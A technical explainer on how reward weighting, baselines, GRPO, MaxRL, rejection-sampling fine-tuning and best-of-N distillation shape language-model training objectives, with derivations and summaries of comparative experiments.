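Suppose the verifier returned −1 for a wrong response instead of 0. Each reward R would become 2R − 1. The constant −1 has no effect on the average update, because the probabilities always sum to one:

Σ π(y|x) · ∇ log π(y|x) = Σ ∇π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0.

The expected gradient therefore doubles and keeps its direction, as if the developer had doubled the learning rate. Subtracting any other constant (a baseline) from the rewards also leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because it depends only on the difference between the weights on correct and wrong responses.

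The noise does change. If a policy has one parameter θ and gives a correct response with probability p = σ(θ), the derivative of log π with respect to θ is 1 − p for a correct response and −p for a wrong one.

| Pass rate | Rewards | Update if correct | Update if wrong | Average update | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 and 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 0.2 | 1 and −1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
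| 0.8 | 1 and 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 1 and −1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

Failures are most informative here when they are common. At a pass rate of 0.2, counting them cuts the number of samples needed for the same relative precision by a factor of seven, but at 0.8 it more than doubles that number.

Discarding failures can also reduce the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. Suppose a question has two correct solutions, A and B, each with probability 0.4, and a wrong one with probability 0.2, and that the policy has one adjustable score per response. Sampling A with a reward of 1 changes the three scores in proportion to 0.6, −0.4 and −0.2, so B becomes less likely even though it is correct. Sampling the wrong solution with a reward of −1 changes them in proportion to 0.4, 0.4 and −0.8, which raises both A and B. Updates on A and B balance at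 first, but random sampling soon makes one more likely, and the policy then samples and reinforces that one more often. Fine-tuning on correct responses keeps shifting probability between A and B even when every response in the batch is correct, whereas a method that subtracts the batch's average reward makes no update in that case.

The difference is largest when the data are stale, that is, generated by an earlier version of the policy. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) examined this case in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*. Suppose a wrong response had probability 0.1 when the batch was generated and now has probability 0.0001. Fresh sampling would produce it about once in 10,000 draws, but it still makes up a tenth of the old batch. With a reward of −1, the objective includes −log π for that response, which grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. When they trained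 an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on grade-school mathematics with plain REINFORCE, the model improved at first, then collapsed into malformed answers.

Deleting the failures removes the unbounded term, so training is stable, but it also keeps the policy closer to the one that generated the data. Le Roux and colleagues instead keep the failures and multiply each failure's weight by the ratio of its current probability to its old probability, capped at 1. In the example, this ratio is 0.001. Correct responses keep their full weight. This method reached substantially higher accuracy than training on the correct responses alone.

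With stale data, even a baseline changes the objective. Subtracting a baseline c from rewards of 1 and −1 gives correct responses a weight of 1 − c and wrong ones a weight of 1 + c in magnitude. In a dataset with equal numbers of each, c = 0.7 gives correct responses 15% of the total weight, and c = −1 gives wrong responses no weight. Accuracy was highest when correct responses had roughly 10% to 20% of the total weight.

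### How averaging changes the objective

A batch normally contains many prompts with different pass rates. For a prompt with pass rate p, the gradient of p is the sum of π · ∇ log π over the correct responses. Dividing by p turns this sum into an average over correct responses:

average of ∇ log π over correct responses = ∇p / p = ∇ log p.

One option is to weight all accepted responses equally, whichever prompt they come from. A prompt with M samples yields M · p accepted responses on average, so it contributes M · ∇p to the gradient. Training then maximises the average pass rate, which is the expected reward. The other option is to average within each prompt first, so that every prompt with an accepted response counts equally. Each such prompt then contributes approximately ∇ log p, and training maximises roughly the average logarithm of the pass rate.

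In the one-parameter model, pooling accepted responses gives a prompt with a 90% pass rate the same total update as a prompt with a 10% pass rate. The easy prompt supplies nine times as many accepted responses, but each produces an update of only 0.1, compared with 0.9 for the hard prompt. Averaging within prompts removes the difference in the number of accepted responses, so the hard prompt's update is nine times as large.

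Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, divides by the standard deviation instead. With M samples for a prompt, the weight on response i is

A_i = (R_i − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If two of eight responses are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so correct responses get 1.73 and wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every weight is zero. The full algorithm also limits how far one batch can move the policy, and often includes a KL penalty.

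In GRPO, subtracting the mean reward does not change the direction of the expected gradient, but dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts. For rewards of 0 or 1, the standard deviation is close to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the prompt's pass rate, so the expected update is about ∇p / √(p(1 − p)). Davis and Recht show that this is the gradient of 2 · arcsin(√p). GRPO therefore maximises a stretched version of the pass rate, in which gains near 0 and 1 count for more than gains in the middle.

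These formulas describe the limit of many samples. With M samples, a prompt yields no correct response with probability (1 − p)^M, and a developer who averages over accepted responses then has nothing to train on. Otherwise the average update is ∇p / p. The weight on ∇p is therefore

(1 − (1 − p)^M) / p.

The weight cannot exceed M, the number of samples. At a pass rate of 0.01 with eight samples, it is 7.7, whereas maximising the logarithm of the pass rate would give a weight of 100. The table compares the weights. The GRPO figures for eight samples come from applying Davis and Recht's general formula with ε = 0.

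| Pass rate | Pooled | Averaged within prompt, many samples | Averaged within prompt, M = 8 | GRPO, many samples | GRPO, M = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 7.7 | 10.1 | 2.6 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 10 | 5.7 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10.1 | 2.6 |

Only the ratios within a column matter, because the learning rate sets the overall scale. With unlimited samples, averaging within prompts gives a prompt with an acceptance rate of 0.01 fifty times the weight of one with a rate of 0.5. With eight samples, the ratio is about four, and for GRPO it is 1.4. The methods therefore differ much less at ordinary sample sizes than they do with unlimited samples.

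A developer who wants to maximise the exact logarithm of the pass rate can keep sampling until they have a fixed number of correct responses. At a pass rate of 0.01, this takes an average of 100 draws per correct response. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation makes the objective roughly the log-odds of the pass rate, and Davis and Recht give a method for approximating any smooth increasing function of the pass rate.

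They see no general reason to prefer any of these objectives to the plain pass rate. With a single prompt, all of them rank policies in the same order, and a network flexible enough to answer every prompt correctly would maximise them all. The choice matters when prompts compete for the same parameters, and it also affects how quickly each prompt's pass rate improves. Suppose a small model can reach pass rates of 0.9 and 0.1 on two prompts, or 0.45 on both. The average pass rate is higher for the first option (0.50 against 0.45), and so is the arcsine objective. The logarithmic objective is higher for the second, because the logarithm falls more from 0.45 to 0.1 than it rises from 0.45 to 0.9.

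If the model never produces a correct response, no choice of weights helps, because every update in this family requires one. The developer must then supply a correct answer from another source or start with easier prompts.

### Maximum likelihood as the target

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the natural objective for a language model that reasons before answering is the logarithm of its pass rate, which is its probability of reaching the correct answer. The paper draws on ordinary classification, where networks learn by maximising the log-probability of the correct label. Developers use expected reward instead because the model samples its reasoning before answering, which prevents them from differentiating the log-probability directly.

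The argument uses the series

log p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

Here (1 − p)^k is the probability that k independent samples all fail, so 1 − (1 − p)^k is pass@k, the probability that at least one of them is correct. The gradient of the logarithm is therefore the gradient of pass@1, plus half the gradient of pass@2, a third of the gradient of pass@3, and so on. Expected-reward training keeps only the first term. Averaging over the correct responses among N samples gives an unbiased estimate of the sum of the first N terms. Extra samples therefore reduce noise and bring the objective closer to the logarithm, whereas in REINFORCE they only reduce noise.

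The practical algorithm, MaxRL, subtracts the prompt's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by that average. If two of eight responses are correct, each correct response gets a weight of 3 and each incorrect one gets −1. GRPO's weights of 1.73 and −0.58 have the same ratio, so on this prompt the two methods push in the same direction and differ only in the size of the update. MaxRL skips prompts with no correct response, which, combined with subtracting the average, shortens the series by one term to N − 1.

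The paper first tested MaxRL on ImageNet, a photo-classification dataset on which exact maximum likelihood training is possible. The network received a reward of 1 when it sampled the correct class. With enough samples per image, MaxRL closely tracked ordinary classification training, while REINFORCE made almost no progress. This result follows from the weights, because an untrained classifier with 1,000 classes has a pass rate of about 0.001. At that pass rate, the gradient of the pass rate in the one-parameter model is about 0.001, while the gradient of its logarithm is nearly 1.

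In a second test, a model with three million parameters learned to solve mazes, with a million mazes available for training. The baselines were GRPO and RLOO. RLOO is a version of REINFORCE that subtracts the average reward of the other samples for the same prompt, and it therefore has a weight of 1. MaxRL with 4 samples per maze outperformed RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 outperformed GRPO with 128.

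When training data were scarce, MaxRL improved more slowly at first than RLOO and GRPO but reached a higher peak. On a fixed set of grade-school mathematics problems, RLOO and GRPO peaked after about 10 passes through the data, and MaxRL overtook them at around 30. MaxRL also kept pass@k above the starting model's for much of training, whereas pass@k fell substantially under the other two methods.

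The largest experiment trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics prompts, using 16 samples per prompt. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four main benchmarks. It improved pass@k over the untrained model in seven of eight settings, while GRPO's pass@k fell at large k. If a perfect verifier picked out the correct answer from repeated samples, a model trained with MaxRL would need 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than one trained with GRPO. That saving depends on the verifier, and the difference in single-answer accuracy was smaller.

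All the methods trained on fresh samples, so these results are good evidence that normalisation matters by itself. They don't isolate the effect of the logarithm's emphasis on hard prompts, because GRPO also gives extra weight to very easy prompts. According to the paper, this may be one reason GRPO loses variety. The theory and the main experiments cover only pass-or-fail rewards.

### When training reuses the same batch

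So far each update has used fresh samples. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, developers usually sample once and then take many steps on the accepted responses. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show what this maximises. Let u = π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x), where π_ref is the policy that generated the data. The average reward of the new policy is then an average over old samples, with each reward multiplied by u. Since u ≥ 1 + log u for every positive u,

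J(π) = Σ π_ref · u · R ≥ Σ π_ref · R · (1 + log u),

provided that no reward is negative. With rewards of 1 and 0, only accepted responses remain on the right-hand side. The only part that depends on the trained policy is the sum of log π over those responses, which is what the imitation loss maximises. Fine-tuning on accepted responses therefore raises a lower bound on the expected reward. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, note that the inequality becomes an equality only when u = 1. The bound is exact at the start and loosens as the policy moves.

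Qin and Springenberg illustrate this with two levers, one that always gives a reward and one that gives a reward half the time. The same probabilities apply to a model that answers true-or-false questions either by working them out, which always succeeds, or by guessing. The reference policy uses each method half the time, and the filter keeps correct guesses along with the worked-out answers.

| Share of questions worked out | Expected reward | Lower bound |
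|---|---|---|
| 50% (reference) | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 67% | 0.833 | 0.792 |
| 90% | 0.950 | 0.642 |
| 100% | 1.000 | −∞ |

The expected reward and the bound have the same slope at the reference policy, so the first step is the same for both, but later steps differ. The bound is highest when the policy works out 67% of its responses, because two-thirds of the accepted responses are worked out. A policy that imitates them perfectly stops there. Going further would reduce the probability of lucky guesses, which also count as good examples in the loss.

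This failure occurs only when the model cannot predict which responses will be accepted. If a verifier always gives the same response the same reward, a policy that reproduces the accepted responses perfectly is correct every time, and the loosened bound does no harm on the training prompts. The failure can still occur on new questions, where the model cannot predict which guesses will succeed.

Sampling new responses from the fine-tuned model makes the bound exact again. Each round of perfect imitation doubles the odds of working a question out, so the rate rises from 67% to 80% after the second round, 89% after the third and 94% after the fourth. Repeated rounds approach the best policy, even though none of them trains on a failure.

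Importance weighting imitates further rounds of sampling without drawing new samples. Qin and Springenberg multiply each accepted response's loss by q(y|x) / π_ref(y|x), where q is a slightly older copy of the policy being trained. Once the policy works out 67% of questions, worked answers have a weight of 1.33 and guesses have a weight of 0.67. Worked answers then make up 80% of the weighted data, the same share as among the responses accepted in a second round.

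The weights can become extremely uneven for long responses. If each of 200 tokens is 5% more probable under q than under π_ref, the response's weight is about 17,000. A few responses would then dominate training. The method therefore clips and smooths the weights, but this also limits how closely the bound can follow the expected reward.

Qin and Springenberg fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 1,000 curated solutions. With importance weights, it scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, while the published model trained on the same data without them scored 56.7%. The competition has 30 problems, so the gap is three problems. On MATH-500, a larger set of problems, the scores were 94.8% with the weights and 94.4% without. Another model had written the solutions and its probabilities were unavailable, so Qin and Springenberg used the starting Qwen model as π_ref.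 The theory therefore applies only loosely to this result. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) later tested the same weighting and found that it trained much like the method the paper proposes but ended with lower scores.

### Why outside demonstrations are different

Whether imitation counts as reinforcement learning depends on who wrote the responses. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) rewrites ordinary fine-tuning on an outside demonstration y* as a policy gradient. The update ∇ log π(y*|x) equals the average, over the policy's own responses, of

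(1 / π(y|x)) · ∇ log π(y|x) if y = y*, and 0 otherwise.

The implied reward is therefore 1/π(y*|x), which is very large when the model would almost never write the demonstration. Accepted responses sampled from the model itself don't have this problem, because an unlikely response rarely enters the dataset and its low frequency cancels the 1/π.

The paper attributes fine-tuning's weak generalisation to the factor 1/π. Its remedy, dynamic fine-tuning, multiplies the loss by the model's probability. Zhu and colleagues prove that this gives a tighter lower bound on expected reward than ordinary fine-tuning. They also find that the policy can drift, because examples it already favours get ever more weight. With 10,000 training examples, dynamic fine-tuning raised a Qwen model's average on mathematics benchmarks from 12.6% to 27.8%, compared with 16.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. On medical questions,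 it lowered a Llama 2 model's average from 31.4% to 29.2%. Adding a KL penalty to dynamic fine-tuning gave averages of 28.8% in mathematics and 42.0% in medicine.

### Expectation-maximisation

Expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method for data with a hidden part, gives another account of repeated rounds. In a mathematics problem, the question and correct answer are known, while the reasoning that connects them is hidden. The probability of the correct answer is a sum over all possible lines of reasoning, and that sum is the pass rate. For any distribution Q over reasoning y,

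log p ≥ Σ Q(y) · log [ π(y, correct answer|x) / Q(y) ].

The expectation step makes this bound exact by setting Q to the distribution of reasoning given that the answer is correct. The responses left after discarding the incorrect ones are samples from this distribution, as Yao and colleagues observed. The maximisation step holds Q fixed and fine-tunes the model to make those responses more probable. If both steps are exact, the log pass rate never falls. In the true-or-false example, the figures of 67%, 80% and 89% come from successive rounds of this method.

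STaR, an early self-training method from 2022, uses a shortcut that departs from this theory. It generates one response by always choosing the most probable token, so its accepted responses are not samples from Q.

The two descriptions of rejection-sampling fine-tuning therefore differ in the number of updates between samplings. A single small step on each batch, averaged within prompts, is a policy gradient step on the approximate log pass rate, while training to convergence on each batch is expectation-maximisation. Most practical systems fall between these extremes.

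### Graded rewards

The equivalence with imitation is less exact when the reward model returns a number instead of a pass or fail. REINFORCE can multiply each update by the score. Adding a constant to all scores for a prompt then leaves the average update unchanged, because the constant acts as a baseline, but it can change the result of score-weighted imitation trained to convergence.

The weak, fair and good responses in the earlier example have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Weighting each response by its reward and imitating the result gives them probabilities of 0%, 43% and 57%. Adding 7 to all three rewards changes these to 45%, 31% and 23%, which is close to the reference policy, even though both reward models fit human comparisons equally well. Weights of exp(r/β), normalised within each prompt, remove the effect of the added constant and lead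 to the reward-tilted policy.

Another option, used by Qin and Springenberg, is to include a response once for every quality threshold it passes, so better responses appear more often in the data. They tested this on simulated walking robots, using recordings of mixed quality. The average score over three tasks was 57.6 with plain filtering, 63.5 with the repeated copies, and 67.2 when importance weights were added. The best reinforcement learning baseline averaged 72.6.

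### Learning the best-of-N distribution

The most common rule for graded rewards is to keep the highest-scoring of N responses to each prompt. Fine-tuning on these responses is called best-of-N distillation. It moves the policy towards the best-of-N distribution, because the imitation loss is lowest when the policy equals that distribution.

When ties are negligible, best-of-N multiplies a response's probability by N · u^(N−1), where u is the share of the policy's responses that score lower. The first step on fresh winners is therefore also a policy gradient step, equal in expectation to a REINFORCE step with this factor as the reward. For N = 4, the reward is 4 for the best response, 0.5 for the median and 0 for the worst. The average reward is 1, so with that as the baseline, the top 37% of responses gain probability at the expense of the rest.

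Plain imitation of winners trains on only one response in N. The BoNBoN method, from the 2024 paper that measured how close best-of-N comes to the highest possible win rate, trains on both the best and the worst. It adds a contrastive loss on this pair to the imitation loss on the best response. Under the best-of-N distribution, log(π/π_ref) is log N + (N − 1) · log u, where u is the share of reference responses that score lower. The average of log u is −1/N for the best of N draws and −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) for the worst. With N = 4, these averages are −0.25 and −2.08, so the two log ratios differ by an average of 3 × 1.83 = 5.5 nats. The contrastive loss pushes the gap between the log ratios towards this value, so the developer does not have to tune β. As in CPO, the imitation term keeps the chosen response from becoming less likely.

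Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, match the whole distribution instead. They minimise a weighted sum of the KL divergence in both directions. One direction is imitation of best-of-N winners. The other, measured on the policy's own responses, is

KL(π ‖ π_N) = KL(π ‖ π_ref) − (N − 1) · (average of log u) − log N,

where u is now the response's rank among the reference policy's responses. Minimising this is the KL-penalised problem that best-of-N solves exactly, with log u as the reward and β = 1/(N − 1). BOND estimates u by comparing each response with samples from the reference policy.

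If the policy could represent any distribution, minimising the KL divergence between it and the best-of-N distribution would give the same result in either direction. For a more limited policy, the results can differ. The imitation direction penalises low probability on responses that best-of-N produces, which favours variety. The other direction penalises the policy for producing responses that are rare under best-of-N.

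BoNBoN can sample once from the starting model and then train on a fixed dataset. BOND needs new responses throughout training, which takes more compute but keeps the data current. The iterative version of BOND repeatedly distils best-of-N with a small N, using a slowly updated copy of the policy as the reference. If each round were exact and the reference were fully updated each time, the effective N would be the product of the Ns used in each round, as it is in repeated top-per-prompt selection.

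## Experiments comparing rejection sampling with reinforcement learning

The first update on fresh accepted responses is a policy-gradient step, but developers make thousands of updates, and the theory does not predict how much later differences between the two methods reduce accuracy. Two experiments seem to disagree. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) found in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* that training on correct responses alone came within a point of GRPO. Chaudhry (2026) found in *Is It RL or Data?* that GRPO was 8 to 11 points ahead. Both experiments used verifiers, so neither result applies directly to learned reward models.

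### Resampling from the current model

Xiong and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model and a three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on a pool of about 860,000 mathematics problems with known answers. In each iteration they drew 1,024 problems, sampled four responses to each from the current model, and then updated it. RAFT, their version of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, trains the model only on the correct responses.

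RAFT++ makes more than one update from each batch, so it uses per-token importance weights to correct for responses sampled from an earlier version of the model. It also clips these weights, so training stops raising a token's probability once it has risen by a set proportion. The table gives average accuracy on three benchmarks, with 16 sampled responses per problem.

| Method | Trains on wrong responses | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
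|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| Iterative DPO | Yes, as rejected responses | 48.8% | – |
| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| REINFORCE, rewards of 1 and −1 | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

Plain RAFT is four points behind GRPO on Qwen, but GRPO also uses importance weights and clipping. RAFT++ adds both to RAFT, so it is the better comparison, and it trails GRPO by 0.2 points on Qwen and 0.8 on Llama. The averages are reported without error bars, and gaps this small could be noise. Clipping matters, because RAFT with importance weights but no clipping did worse than plain RAFT.

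The two methods differed more during training than at the end. RAFT++ improved faster for roughly the first 100 iterations, then slowed, and GRPO overtook it. The entropy of the RAFT++ policy also fell much faster. Xiong and colleagues argue that a low-entropy policy samples fewer distinct solutions, which leaves fewer new ones to reinforce. An experiment on Llama supports this. Raising the upper clipping limit to 28%, which lets the probability of unlikely tokens increase more with each batch, kept entropy higher and improved the later results, although the model still trained only on successful responses.

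They also tested why GRPO outperforms plain REINFORCE by changing one part of REINFORCE at a time on the Llama model. Removing prompts whose four responses were all wrong gave the largest improvement. Removing prompts whose responses were all correct helped little, and dividing rewards by their standard deviation added almost nothing. GRPO gives zero weight to both kinds of prompt, and much of its advantage seems to come from ignoring those with only wrong responses. A version of REINFORCE that drops both kinds scored 56.4% on Qwen and 28.5% on Llama, level with GRPO.

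It may seem odd that these prompts do harm, because on average they push the policy in the right direction. With rewards of 1 and −1, the expected update for a prompt with pass rate p is 2∇p. If there are M samples per prompt, the batches in which all of them are wrong contribute

(1 − p)^(M−1) · ∇p

of that total. For p = 0.1 and M = 4 this is 0.73∇p, so removing these batches sacrifices over a third of the expected push. The harm must therefore come from noise or from reusing the batch. Lowering the probability of four wrong responses moves that probability elsewhere, and on a hard problem most of the alternatives are wrong too. The finding also depends on the rewards of 1 and −1, because with 1 and 0 these prompts would contribute nothing to REINFORCE.

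### Sampling once from the starting model

Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base on computer-generated counting puzzles. One of them starts with the integers from 7 to 32, keeps the multiples of 7, alters them in three more steps and asks for the most frequent result. Eight responses per puzzle from the untrained model determined its difficulty: easy if at least six were correct, hard if at most one was. There were three sets of training prompts:

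- 100 easy puzzles.
- 100 mixed puzzles, about a third each easy, medium and hard.
- 73 curated puzzles, the ones from the mixed set with at least one correct and one wrong response among the eight. These are the puzzles likely to give GRPO something to learn from at the start.

For rejection-sampling fine-tuning, Chaudhry drew 192 responses per puzzle from the untrained model in a single round, then trained on all the distinct correct ones for several epochs. GRPO ran for 300 steps, with eight new responses to each of eight puzzles at every step. Both methods therefore used 19,200 responses on the easy and mixed sets, but on the curated set fine-tuning had only 14,016. Chaudhry did 27 tuning runs for fine-tuning but used a single recipe from earlier work for GRPO, which favours fine-tuning.

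Chaudhry registered the hypotheses, predictions and success criterion before the first training run in September 2026. A difference counted if it was more than twice the pooled standard deviation across seeds on 300 test puzzles and had the same sign on 200 longer, harder ones. Of the comparisons between GRPO and fine-tuning, Chaudhry registered only the curated one. The plan was to give both methods equal sampling budgets, but GRPO received more samples. Chaudhry added the easy and mixed comparisons after seeing the test results. These show similar gaps with equal budgets, so the extra samples probably don't explain GRPO's lead in the curated comparison.

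| Training method | Easy prompts | Mixed prompts | Curated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 65.9% | 69.6% | 66.9% |
| GRPO | 74.3% | 78.8% | 77.8% |
| GRPO's lead (points) | 8.4 | 9.2 | 10.9 |

These scores come from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token. The untrained model scored 67.3%, so fine-tuning hardly changed greedy accuracy, and GRPO's lead over the fine-tuned models is about as large as its gain over the untrained model. Most of GRPO's gain on the mixed and curated sets came from hard test puzzles, where the untrained model scored 29.0%, the fine-tuned models scored 23.3% to 29.7%, and GRPO with mixed prompts scored 58.0%.

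Two control runs used GRPO on the mixed prompts with rewards that ignored correctness. A random reward lowered accuracy to 47.7%, and a reward for stating a final answer in the right format gave 63.7%. Each control used one seed, but the results suggest that GRPO's gain depends on rewarding correct answers and not just on more training.

Models trained with GRPO wrote longer responses and more often hit the limit of 4,352 tokens. Chaudhry scored truncated responses as wrong. GRPO would still lead by 6.0 to 7.8 points if every truncated fine-tuning response were counted as correct and every truncated GRPO response as wrong. On the longer puzzles, 20% to 55% of GRPO's responses were truncated, which is too many to draw a conclusion.

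The effect of the training looks different with repeated sampling. In the table below, the single-sample column covers all 300 test puzzles, and the other two columns cover the first 100.

| Model | One sample | At least one correct in 8 | At least one correct in 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 42.5% | 80.3% | 98.0% |
| Fine-tuned, curated prompts | 51.2% | 83.0% | 95.3% |
| GRPO, curated prompts | 76.3% | 92.7% | 96.7% |
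| GRPO, format reward only | 60.3% | 82.7% | 94.0% |

GRPO made the model much more reliable, but with 64 attempts the untrained model already solved nearly everything. The small declines in the last column are within the uncertainty of a 100-puzzle sample, though real declines would not be surprising. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proved that, in a simplified mathematical model of reasoning, RAFT, REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO without a KL penalty all eventually lose rare but correct lines of reasoning. Avoiding easy prompts or adding a KL penalty helps preserve them.

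Single-sample accuracy also gives a fairer comparison with the earlier experiment, because Xiong and colleagues scored sampled responses too. On this measure, GRPO leads fine-tuning by 17 to 25 points across Chaudhry's three prompt sets, so the two experiments disagree more. Formatting may explain some of the disagreement, since the format reward alone raised single-sample accuracy by 18 points.

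These results come from one synthetic task, one base model and three seeds per method. The fine-tuning runs shared one set of samples, so their spread across seeds understates the real uncertainty. Evaluating the same model on a different machine changed test accuracy by up to 2.3 points, which is small compared with GRPO's lead but close in size to some of the smaller effects.

### Freshness, hard prompts and failures

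The experiments differ in how recently the model generated its training responses. To test the effect of this difference, Chaudhry ran three rounds of fine-tuning on the curated prompts, drawing 64 new responses per prompt from the latest model in each round after the first. Accuracy rose from 66.9% to 70.1%, closing 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap. Single-sample accuracy recovered nearly the same share, 7.3 of 25.1 points.

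This estimate of about 30% could be too high or too low. The three-round version also trained on more accepted responses and took more optimiser steps, so the freshness of the samples may account for less than 30%. But it used only three sets of samples while GRPO used 300, so fully fresh samples might recover more. The 3.2-point difference is also not much larger than the variation between machines.

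In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (July 2026), Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe kept the responses fresh for both methods and still found a gap between them. They trained a small network from scratch to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules. The network then had to reduce a string to a target letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took too many tokens, so the network had to find valid shortcuts that combined several rules. The verifier checked only the format and the final letter.

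GRPO and rejection-sampling fine-tuning used the same distribution of prompts, and both sampled from the current model. Fine-tuning improved faster at first and then levelled off, while GRPO kept improving, with the largest gap on the hardest problems. Xiong and colleagues saw the same pattern, but the final difference was much larger in this experiment. The model trained with GRPO also solved problems in 16 attempts that the starting model never solved in 1,024. Chaudhry's puzzles could hardly have shown such a gain, because the model already solved 98% of them in 64 attempts before training.

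Because the rules were known, Abdulsalam and colleagues could check every step. Fine-tuning produced many shortcuts, but most were invalid. They attribute this to fine-tuning copying successful responses whole, including any invalid steps that didn't prevent success. GRPO compares successes with failures on the same prompt. If two of eight responses succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one success and five failures, GRPO weights each success by 1.73 and each failure by −0.58. The shortcut's total weight is then 1.73 − 5 × 0.58, or about −1.2, so GRPO makes it less likely.

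This explanation is incomplete for fresh samples. The shortcut appears in six of the eight responses but only half of the successes, so imitating the successes would also make it rarer. The earlier algebra on baselines showed that discarding failures doesn't reverse the average update. The gap must therefore involve sampling noise, repeated updates on a batch or the relative weights of different prompts, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

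Hard prompts are another candidate. In Chaudhry's mixed set, 34 of the 100 puzzles were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 accepted responses, or 7.5%. GRPO's weights correct little of this imbalance. With eight samples per prompt, they favour prompts with a pass rate of 0.01 over prompts with a pass rate of 0.5 by a factor of only 1.4 relative to pooled fine-tuning.

The difference may grow later in training because GRPO stops learning from a prompt once all its responses are correct, while fine-tuning keeps imitating the same easy solutions in every epoch. Over Chaudhry's mixed runs, the share of groups without any signal rose from 26–29% to 61–70%. The curated set was meant to reproduce GRPO's filter, but fine-tuning scored 2.7 points lower on it than on the mixed set, contrary to the registered prediction. The curated set did not test equal weighting, because easy puzzles still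 had more accepted responses. Limiting the number of responses per puzzle would have tested it.

The easy set gives better evidence because it contained no hard puzzles for either method. GRPO still led by 8.4 points there, so the neglect of hard prompts cannot explain most of that gap, though it may add to the gap elsewhere. The RAFT++ result supports the same conclusion, because RAFT++ also pools all correct responses and nearly matched GRPO.

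The evidence on the value of training on wrong responses is mixed. RAFT++ discarded them and lost less than a point, and part of that loss came from a drop in entropy, which a looser clipping limit could reduce. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025), cited by Chaudhry, found that penalising wrong responses alone often matched GRPO. Reinforcing correct responses alone raised single-attempt accuracy but lowered the chance of success over many attempts. Wrong responses clearly carry usable information, but their value depends on how the algorithm weights them, as the all-wrong prompts showed.

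The number of training prompts could matter as much as these three differences. Xiong and colleagues drew about a thousand problems per iteration from a very large pool, while Chaudhry trained for several epochs on responses to at most 100 puzzles. A model trained on so few prompts can lower its imitation loss by memorising particular solutions. The remaining 7.7-point gap between GRPO and three-round fine-tuning mixes this possible effect with the effects of using failures, more frequent sampling, a higher learning rate and more samples. Running RAFT++ on Chaudhry's puzzles, with responses resampled at every step, would help separate these effects, but that experiment is missing.

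### Comparisons with learned reward models

*WebGPT* (2021) contains the best-known direct comparison with a learned reward model. It describes a 175-billion-parameter model that answered questions by searching the web. Its developers first trained the model to imitate human demonstrations, then fitted a reward model to about 16,000 comparisons. They used the reward model both for PPO with a KL penalty and for best-of-64 selection. People preferred the best-of-64 answers to the imitation model's answers 68% of the time, and preferred the PPO model's answers to the imitation model's 58% of the time. Applying best-of-N to the PPO model added little to best-of-N alone.

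The comparison favours selection partly because best-of-64 generates 64 answers for every question, while the PPO model generates one. Each attempt also involved fresh web searches, and the best answer was chosen after all of them had finished. The developers suggested that selection also had an advantage because PPO needed tuning and because the reward model, trained mainly on data from imitation and best-of-N policies, may have been less reliable on PPO's responses. They also found that careful tuning of the imitation model closed much of the gap they had first seen between it and PPO. The comparison tested selection only at the time of use, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning on the selected answers would have beaten PPO.

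Two years later, Meta used both kinds of training to develop the chat model in *Llama 2* (2023), which went through five successive versions. Up to the fourth, developers used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning, with the reward model choosing the best of several responses to each prompt. After that, they ran PPO on the fine-tuned model and then sampled again. The paper calls both methods reinforcement learning algorithms. It describes rejection sampling as broader because it tries many responses per prompt, and PPO as deeper because it samples each response from a policy that earlier steps have already improved. This difference became less pronounced over repeated rounds.

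Comparing these versions does not isolate the effect of PPO, because later versions also had more human comparisons and better reward models. The third version, trained only on fresh samples from the second, became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta fixed this by adding the best responses from all earlier rounds. Meta also ran rejection sampling only on the 70-billion-parameter model and trained the smaller models on its responses. The smaller models were therefore imitating a stronger model, so the argument that treats accepted responses as the model's own did not apply to them.

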